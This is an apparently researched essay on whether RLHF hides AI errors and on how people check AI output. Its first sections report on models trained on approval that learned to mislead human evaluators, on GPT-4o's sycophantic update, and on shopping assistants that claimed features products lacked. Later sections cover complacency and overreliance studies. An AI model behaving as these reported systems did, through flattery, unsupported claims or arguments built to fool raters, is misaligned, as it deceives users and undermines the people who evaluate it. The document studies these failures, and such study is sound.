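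They traced this to two faults. The model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged the shortened text insufficient to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true. A model trained this way usually can't find the right answer, and it gets no more reward for finding it than for defending the wrong one well.

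Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, the only setting they tested. They gave both models the full story. Because the original Llama 2 model can't take in such long texts, they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions so that it would flag quotations that didn't appear in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

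This doesn't show which change mattered, so they took the full stories away again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement probably depended on having the stories. But the score no longer rose as correctness fell. This contradicts the post's summary, which attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text. Either the newer model or the new instructions were enough to remove it.

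They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would miss a larger or smaller share of the retrained model's errors. Its remaining wrong answers could be just as persuasive as those in the original experiment, but people would still miss fewer errors overall. If 51% of answers are wrong before training and people miss 46.7% of those, about 24 in 100 answers are undetected errors. If 28% are wrong after training and people miss them at the original study's higher rate of 70.2%, about 20 in 100 are undetected errors.

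### How much of the finding survives

Wen's team replied that the faults were part of the design because they wanted to simulate flawed supervision. They described the work as a *model organism* study, in which researchers build a small example of a problem to examine it. Real raters with limited time can't check a long text either. Popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to accept this. The team also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

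The last point is fair, but the reply is weaker on realism. Even a hurried rater can look up one suspicious quotation, which a reward model without the story can't do. Earlier experiments that the team cites as precedents gave the judges other help, including a tool that verified quotations. As Chandna and colleagues note, the paper also called its pipeline standard without mentioning either restriction, so a reader would reasonably have mistaken the results for an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

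The human results are still informative because the evaluators, unlike the reward model, could read the whole story and had money at stake, yet they missed far more of the trained model's errors. So a model trained against an automatic score can learn to mislead people who took no part in its training. The closest parallel in commercial training would be a question that the model can't answer from the information it has, rated by someone who can't check the reply. Such questions surely come up, but it's hard to believe that they make up almost nine-tenths of any serious developer's training data.

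The control run complicates the criticism a little, because correctness rose when the reward was true correctness. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could learn something from them, so the uninformative reward must be partly responsible for the lack of progress.

The programming result is less in doubt. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the result, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun that training.

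This result also applies most widely, because its reward came from two easy tests rather than human ratings. Replacing raters with automatic tests therefore doesn't solve the problem if those tests are as shallow as the ones users would write, since a model can learn to write programs that pass both.

No later experiment seems to have repeated the central measurement, in which people judge the same model's wrong outputs before and after training on human approval. The evidence from human evaluators therefore comes from two small models released around 2023 and about 150 hours of evaluation.

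### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

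OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same signal as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, training on those ratings will produce more agreement, and a trial that counts such ratings will show an improvement. Only the expert testers, who used a different standard, noticed something wrong.

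The episode is mixed evidence that training hides errors. The new behaviour got past the evaluations and the trial, but within two days of full release OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Flattery repeated across millions of conversations is easier to spot than a wrong profit margin in a single summary. OpenAI also did not publish a count of the false statements that users had accepted or a test of the thumbs signal on its own.

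The episode also concerns users' feedback, which differs from paid annotators' ratings. Users rate replies to their own questions, often about their own plans and opinions, and usually don't know the right answer. A developer can give annotators instructions, reference material and more time, and annotators have less reason to enjoy being agreed with. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading models in practice, but they question how much this happens in standard training on annotators' ratings.

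The experiments separate user feedback from careful annotation less clearly. Wen and colleagues' general reward is based on Chatbot Arena votes, which come from ordinary users, so the result with that reward is better evidence about user feedback than about careful annotation. But Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in evaluators' judgements. Paying people to rate replies probably weakens this bias, but it hasn't removed it.

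### Rating an answer after its consequences

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. An experiment published a few months earlier shows why the timing of feedback matters.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants based on small Llama models. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer could see at most the price and had to ask about the rest. A larger Llama model played the customers and rated the service. When it rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training while the value of the purchases fell. A purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price, if it met the customer's requirement and −1 if it didn't, while buying nothing scored 0. The average ended up below zero, which is worse than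 if the customers had bought nothing.

In one case the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, and the customer could not have known this when rating the assistant. Liang and colleagues therefore tried asking for a rating only after showing the simulated customer what it had bought. Satisfaction and value then rose together. In a separate study, real people also made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used assistants trained this way rather than on immediate ratings.

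Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Machine Bullshit*) then examined what the assistants trained on immediate ratings had learned to say. They controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted, and used another language model to record whether the assistant claimed the product had it.

| What the assistant knew (Llama 3 8B) | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
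|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, the assistant's information supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. After training, a customer who hears that a product has the feature learns much less from that claim, just as the reader in the earlier example learned nothing from quotations once every answer had them.

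The assistant's answers to direct multiple-choice questions suggested that it still had much of the information about the products but no longer reported it reliably. A better reward might therefore make its answers honest again without teaching it new facts.

Both experiments differ greatly from commercial training. An AI model took the place of human raters, and the reward was based only on customer satisfaction, whereas OpenAI combines several signals. The experiments also measure false claims and bad purchases, but not how often people recognise a claim as false.

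Delayed ratings can help only when the consequences expose the error. Someone who buys a television will eventually find out its resolution, but a manager may never learn that the profit margin in a report was wrong.

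## Whether people check less when errors are rare

People can miss even an obvious error if they don't look at the output. The rarity view predicts that they will look less as errors become rarer. Psychologists tested versions of this idea on cockpit automation decades before chatbots existed. Their experiments, and later ones with AI, help answer whether people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and whether more errors get through as a result. As the earlier calculations showed, people can catch a smaller share without more errors getting through.

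### Experiments on older automation

The best-known experiment is reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for faults, and they had to catch any faults the routine missed. The routine detected a constant share of faults for some people, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching the missed faults than people with the alternating one.

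In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) give more detail on this design in an earlier report on 24 people. The screen showed four meters, and 16 times in each ten-minute block a pointer drifted from its normal position. The routine corrected 14 of these faults at its more reliable setting and nine at its less reliable setting, leaving two or seven for the person. The researchers told participants that the routine wasn't completely reliable, but also asked them to focus on the other two tasks. After the fourth block, people with the alternating routine caught more than 80% of the faults left to them, while people with a constant routine continued to catch few. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never matched the alternating group.

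This is weaker support for the rarity view than it seems, because the researchers compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and both groups had to catch an average of 4.5 faults per block. The comparison that tests rarity is within the constant group, where people with two faults to catch per block did not do significantly worse than people with seven. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. Probably only six people worked at each constant level, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. But if the catch rates really were equal, people missed three and a half times as many faults with the less reliable routine.

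The researchers explained this using what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a fixed idea of a device when they first use it and repetition reinforces that idea. On this account, a steadily mediocre system can make people complacent, while one whose quality visibly changes keeps them alert.

Most people would also call a routine that misses one fault in eight unreliable. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) examined the effects of reliability, trust, experience and monitoring complexity in two studies of people operating a manual flight task. Bailey's dissertation on the same subject, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), concluded that more complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected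 states in a highly reliable system. That would put experienced users with complicated work at most risk.

People working without automation also miss rare targets more often than common ones. Wolfe and colleagues documented this *prevalence effect* in visual search in 2005, and other researchers have studied it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The share of cancerous cells ranged from 10% to 90%, and the students knew the share before each block. As cancerous cells became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms about healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them.

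That comes to about five missed cells per 100 images. If half of the cells had been cancerous, students would have missed just as many by overlooking one in ten of the cancerous ones.

### Less attention or a higher threshold

When errors are rare, people could catch a smaller share of them because they pay less attention, skipping some outputs or only glancing at them. Or they may look as carefully as before but want stronger evidence before they call something wrong. In signal detection terms, the first is lower sensitivity and the second is a higher criterion.

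The catch rate alone can't show whether people are examining fewer outputs or have raised their threshold for rejecting one. Suppose someone who examines every output catches 80% of the errors and rejects 20% of the right outputs. If they start examining only half and accept the rest unread, both rates halve, to 40% and 10%. If they still examine everything but raise their threshold until they catch 40% of the errors, they reject only about 3% of the right outputs. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by the rate of false rejections. Recording how long people spend on each output also helps, since skipping saves time.

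A higher threshold can be perfectly sensible. If nearly all outputs are right, then a slightly odd-looking one is probably right too. For a checker who considers a miss and a false rejection equally bad, the best criterion is

criterion = ln[(1 − error rate) ÷ error rate] ÷ sensitivity

The table shows what happens if the checker's sensitivity stays at 1.7, as in the earlier example of the two checkers.

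| Error rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Undetected errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 10 |
| 30% | 64% | 9% | 11 |
| 10% | 33% | 2% | 7 |
| 1% | 3% | Almost 0% | 1 |

The catch rate drops sharply, but the number of undetected errors rises only slightly before it falls. A very low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that anyone has been careless.

The flight simulation suggests that people missed faults because they paid less attention, not because they raised their threshold for reporting one. When participants in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues had only the monitoring task, they detected faults very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. A higher threshold should have lowered detection there too. The cell image study suggests that the threshold did rise, because students had to answer for every image and their false alarms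 fell as their misses rose.

If one person misses an error because they are distracted, a second person may notice it. But if rarity has raised everyone's threshold for flagging an error, they will tend to miss the same things. Epping and colleagues combined the students' answers by majority vote, using seven answers per image. This generally reduced mistakes, but it increased misses when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. When each person is more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, a majority is even more likely to miss it.

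Showing people more targets can reduce how many they miss. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. The platform mixes unlabelled images with images whose correct labels are already known, and gives feedback on the known ones. The researchers kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20%. People missed fewer of these cells when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. They also missed fewer when they could give a probability instead of answering yes or no.

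Evaluators of AI output could use the same method by mixing known errors into the work they judge. This would avoid Bainbridge's objection to making a computer fail more often, because the planted errors needn't reach the system's users. But the participants in this experiment were checking for diseased cells, not errors in AI output. Someone reading a fluent report may not know what to look for, and more practice examples would help less with that problem.

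### Error rates and the use of AI

The most direct test of error rates among experiments with generative AI measured how much people wanted to use a tool, not whether they checked it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

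Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. For each diagram, a program drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time and doesn't care about risk or effort should bid $0.45.

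| Errors participants had seen | Average bid | Break-even bid at the same error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the break-even value fell by 20 cents. They undervalued the best tool most. Part of the gap may have arisen because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have expected to do worse than the person in the demonstration.

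The bids don't measure how often people catch errors, because Anthis and colleagues showed participants which diagrams had failed. They do help address the concern that greater use could cancel out an improvement. If every price in the range were equally likely, people would use the tool with a 10% error rate about 29% more often than the one with a 50% error rate, but the total number of errors would still fall by about three-quarters.

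Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams, being more surprising, to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, respectively, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

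When the AI failed to draw three boxes in a row, participants' use of it fell hardly more than when it failed on a complicated diagram. This fits poorly with one part of the visibility view, that silly mistakes teach users caution. Easy failures did lower participants' general expectations of AI more, so such mistakes may change what people think of a system without much changing whether they use it.

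### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the AI's error rate and hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the correct answers were known.

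Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to get no AI advice, or advice that was right about 75%, about 85% or practically 100% of the time. He told them what accuracy to expect, and after each of the first 12 applications he told them whether they had decided correctly. The results come from the remaining 32 applications and are approximate here because he adjusted them for differences between recruiters.

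| | No AI | AI right 75% | AI right 85% | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Decided correctly | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters clearly spent less time on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters who had no AI. So the 75% AI made people work more than usual, perhaps because they had to compare its doubtful advice with their own opinion.

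The difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI did better on a second measure, which also accounted for how confident they were, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary for managers, calls the results "clear and striking", which is true of the time recruiters spent but not of how well they decided.

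Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises two further problems. First, the AI descriptions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so the wording may have caused part of the effect. Second, the 85% AI would have outperformed every group except the one with perfect advice if nobody had overruled it, so Collins thinks recruiters with the better AI should have relied on it more.

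Dell’Acqua didn't report catch rates, but his figures allow a rough estimate. When a recruiter overrules advice on a yes-or-no decision, they either correct an error or reject right advice. Therefore,

correct decisions = right advice + errors caught − right advice rejected

With the AI that was right 85% of the time, recruiters overruled 26 of every 100 recommendations and ended up about 11 percentage points less accurate than the AI. They must have caught about 8 of its 15 errors and rejected about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations.

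For the 75% AI, the same calculation gives a catch rate of about 95%, which is hard to believe when recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own. The estimate is this high because it uses the figure of 53% for how often recruiters followed the AI. Two judges who are each right about 75% of the time and err independently would agree about 63% of the time. If recruiters had agreed with the AI that often, they would have caught about 75% of its errors, still well above the figure of about 52% for the better AI.

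This is the best sign in these experiments that people catch a smaller share of an AI's errors when it makes fewer of them, but it isn't good evidence that more errors get through overall. If recruiters caught 75% of the worse AI's 25 errors, they missed about 6, compared with 7 of the better AI's 15. The inputs are too rough to treat those two numbers as different.

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model works much like the earlier calculation, in which a user stopped checking when the error rate fell from 5% to 4%. In the model, a person makes the effort to find the right answer only when they have enough doubt about the machine's judgement. Undetected errors jump when the person stops checking. If the machine keeps improving, the person still catches no errors, but undetected errors fall again because the machine makes fewer. In the earlier calculation, undetected errors rise from 1% of outputs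 to 4%, then return to 1% when the error rate falls to 1%.

The model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, and Dell'Acqua says he made this assumption for simplicity. The assumption makes inattention look more harmful than it was for his recruiters, who would have done better if they had always accepted the 85%-accurate AI's advice.

### Fact-checkers who overrule good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who could tell when errors were likely to be rare. They paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed them the probability that each statement was true, based on GPT-4o's assessment. The probabilities were calibrated, so about 5% of the statements rated 95% likely to be true were false. The expected error rate therefore varied with the probability shown.

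Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the rarity view predicts, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgement. Their larger problem was underreliance. On statements where the AI was confident, they did worse than they would have by following it, so they must have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. In an interview by Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring says that people sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true.

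Agarwal and colleagues trace this mainly to overconfidence. People gave about the right weight to the AI's assessment but too much to their own. The best policy they found was to accept the AI's answer automatically when the AI was confident and to leave the statements it was unsure about to people. Nobody checks the confident answers under this policy, so every error among them gets through. Overall accuracy still improves, because nobody overrules the correct ones either.

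That conclusion depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If publishing a false claim does more harm than doubting a true one, it may be worth keeping people involved even though they reject more right answers than wrong ones.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. People would still judge some of the statements, but the person and AI together would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The researchers didn't run a new experiment, so the estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produced it. That is plausible when people see only a number, but less safe if the AI also argues for its answer, since a newer model might argue better.

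Professionals can also rely too little on AI. Moehring also describes a study of more than 225 radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of them. On average, the AI's help didn't make them more accurate. They improved when its predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain. Unlike the fact-checkers, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its reading as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were looking at.

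So people can check less when errors are rare and still rely on AI too little. Showing paid participants one prediction after another in an experiment prompts them to form an opinion about each. A manager who receives a finished report has no such prompt, so these results probably understate how often people accept AI output without reading it.

### What happens after people see an error

If one visible error made people distrust a system permanently, complacency wouldn't last. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported a strong reaction of this kind in 2015 and called it *algorithm aversion*. Anthis and colleagues summarise it as people abandoning fairly simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judging them more harshly than human advisers who err.

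Other researchers have found the opposite preference, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people favour an algorithm's judgement over a human's. The more recent experiments also fit poorly with a general aversion to algorithms. People who had watched an AI tool fail half the time still bid $0.21 to use it, only 22% less than people who had watched it fail once in ten attempts. The fact-checkers overruled good advice out of overconfidence in themselves rather than aversion to algorithms. The radiologists are a better example of distrust, but even they moved their assessments towards the AI's.

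Aversion could also be useful. In Dell'Acqua's model, underestimating the machine never makes decisions worse, because it only leads people to check more, and checking always works. Real recruiters, however, made their decisions worse by overruling an AI that was more accurate than they were. Seeing an error is a good reason to check similar outputs, but not to ignore a system that is still right more often than its user.

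It is less clear how long people stay alert after an error. In the flight simulation, the constant group didn't reach the level of people whose routine had varied all along, even after the automatic routine failed completely. Dhuliawala and colleagues tracked how trust recovers after errors in multiple-choice advice on maths and trivia. Anthis and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far findings from such simple tools apply to generative AI, where people write open-ended requests and work with long outputs.

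Only errors that people notice can lower their trust. In the earlier example, users noticed an error in about one in six of the older system's outputs but only one in fifty of the improved system's. If people became less careful after twenty outputs in a row with no error they noticed, users of the older system would rarely reach that point, while users of the improved system would be less careful most of the time.

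### Making people answer for misses

People might keep checking a reliable system if they had to answer for the errors they missed. In the earlier calculation, a user who lost an hour to each undetected error had reason to check whenever the error rate was above about 4%. If a client bears most of the loss, so that the user loses only 12 minutes to each undetected error, the user has reason to check only when the rate is above about 21%. Accountability can bring that threshold back down by making the user care about the client's loss.

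The experiments on recruiters, fact-checkers and diagrams don't show whether accountability works in practice, because none of them varied it. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive. But all of his recruiters could earn the same bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, so he couldn't test this.

Holding checkers accountable only for misses could also backfire. Take the checker with a sensitivity of 1.7 and a system with an error rate of 10%. If the checker is penalized nine times as heavily for a miss as for a false rejection, their best threshold for rejecting an output drops back to where it was when half of the outputs were wrong. They are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, so although they catch 8 errors in 100 outputs instead of 3, they also reject about 18 right outputs instead of one or two.

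### Losing the skill to check

People may lose skills as they use AI. Afisha Daily, a Russian magazine, relays a Guardian report on a four-week experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 67 participants judged whether news headlines and images were real. AI helped them spot fakes during the experiment, but by the end their ability to do so without help had fallen by 15.3%.

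This decline supports Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they no longer practise, and the task was close to checking. Skill loss differs from complacency because a complacent person could catch the error by looking, while someone who has lost the skill may look and still miss it. But the news account describes no comparison group that went without AI for the four weeks. Without one, boredom or harder test items could also explain the decline. The participants were looking for fake news, and catching an AI's mistakes may depend on other skills, such as knowing the subject.

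A loss of this size would matter, but a better system could offset it. In the earlier example, people caught 40% of the improved system's 50 errors. If their checks became 15.3% less effective, they would catch about 34%, and undetected errors would rise from 30 to 33. Lowering the system's error rate from 5% to about 4.5% would cancel that increase. The decline would be harder to offset if it continued beyond four weeks. According to Afisha Daily, the harm comes from tools that give ready-made answers, and chatbots that ask guiding questions may help.

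## How often people accept wrong AI answers

In the experiments on recruiters and fact-checkers, people often overruled an AI that was right. Neither experiment directly measured how often they accepted wrong answers. Researchers have to know which answers are wrong to measure that, so most plant the errors themselves.

### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 1,372 participants. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

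A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. In the first study, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 worked without it.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
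|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed it when they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

When people consulted the chatbot, they accepted about 80% of its wrong answers, but they consulted it on only about half of the questions. Across all the questions it was set to get wrong, they accepted its answer 42% of the time (52.8% × 79.8%).

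The higher figure comes from people who chose to ask the chatbot, and they weren't a random sample. Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed its wrong answers more often. If everyone had seen its answer to every question, the miss rate would probably have been below 80%.

Many people who accepted a wrong answer would have got the question wrong anyway, because the chatbot made the same mistake that people tend to make on the puzzle. The faulty chatbot reduced the number of right answers by 14 per 100 questions, about a third of the 42 on which people accepted its error. If those who consulted it would otherwise have been right as often as people without a chatbot, they lost roughly 60% of the right answers they would have reached. The 60% figure is closer to the stricter definition of overreliance, which counts only people who abandon a right answer.

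Participants rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, 20% of the time compared with 7%. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.6, far below the 1.7 of the two checkers in the earlier example. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

### Time limits, rewards and feedback

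Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason for these misses. In the second study, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. When these participants consulted the chatbot, they followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for those with no time limit.

The third study tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. Some participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether their answer was correct. The others received neither rewards nor feedback.

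| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected its right answers | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Answered correctly without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only questions on which people consulted the chatbot. People with rewards and feedback caught more than twice as many errors, though they still missed most of them. They also rejected fewer right answers, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. Their sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

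People also did much better on their own when they had rewards and feedback. But a faulty chatbot left them 19 points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points for those without them, so trying harder didn't reduce the harm from bad advice.

The study can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters outside the laboratory because an employer can reward accuracy but often can't tell people right away which of their answers were wrong, since people usually ask a chatbot when the correct answer isn't already known.

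### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who can't judge an AI's answer can say "I don't know" instead of accepting it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions incorrectly. In four of the experiments, the researchers used wrong answers they had recorded from the AI earlier.

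In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. Across the experiments that scored answers, the share of right answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it when no money was at stake.

An experiment with 843 people shows where the extra wrong answers came from. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the first two rows.

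| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

When no money was at stake, access to AI added 47 wrong answers per 100 questions. On net, 30 of these replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer. When money was at stake, participants could expect to gain by answering only if they had a better than even chance of being right. People without AI lost about half a cent per question on average, while people with AI lost 6 cents, a worse result than if they had declined every question.

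The scoring may explain part of the fall in right answers. Monica drives a Toyota Aygo, but Marcoccia and colleagues also accepted "a car" as correct. Someone who guessed "a car" without AI was therefore marked right, while someone who copied the AI's more specific "Fiat 500" was marked wrong.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. Without stakes, people answered "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. This drop therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI, unlike the 80% miss rate for the puzzles.

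Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the model fails. Someone whose usual chatbot gets most factual questions right has good reason to prefer its answer to no answer. Many participants would probably meet Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, under which reliance is appropriate if people defer to whichever party is more likely to be right.

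In ordinary use, taking an AI's answer instead of saying "I don't know" could do more good than harm. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 30 people who do this end up with 27 right answers and three wrong ones. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their questions in July 2026, the models got most of them right, but all three got the one about Monica's car wrong.

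The experiments are therefore good evidence that people rarely say "I don't know" when an AI gives them a plausible wrong answer, but they don't measure how often AI gives such answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI is usually right. The experiment that measured confidence had a more troubling result. When no money was at stake, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it, so those with AI would have had little reason to check their answers later.

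### Whether expertise protects

Few people remember what a minor film character drives, so the participants could hardly have recognised the error from memory. Experts can compare an AI's answer with what they know, so they should catch more of its errors within their field.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that only partly supports this. According to the review, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious they look. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

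| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the images wrong. A hospital using a reliable system would see little benefit from experience, and might underestimate how much it needs experienced people when the system errs.

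Knowing about AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70% did. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other's. The group given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

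Both groups had access to AI, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. Physicians who ignored the bad advice entirely would still have scored lower than the other group if good advice helped that group. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether it helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it. The review also cites findings that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

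In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers and a grade of 5 out of 10. Each answer was already marked right or wrong, so the grade was very easy to check. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had, then asked the teachers what grade they would give.

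| | Average distance from the fair grade: colleague | Average distance from the fair grade: AI |
|---|---|---|
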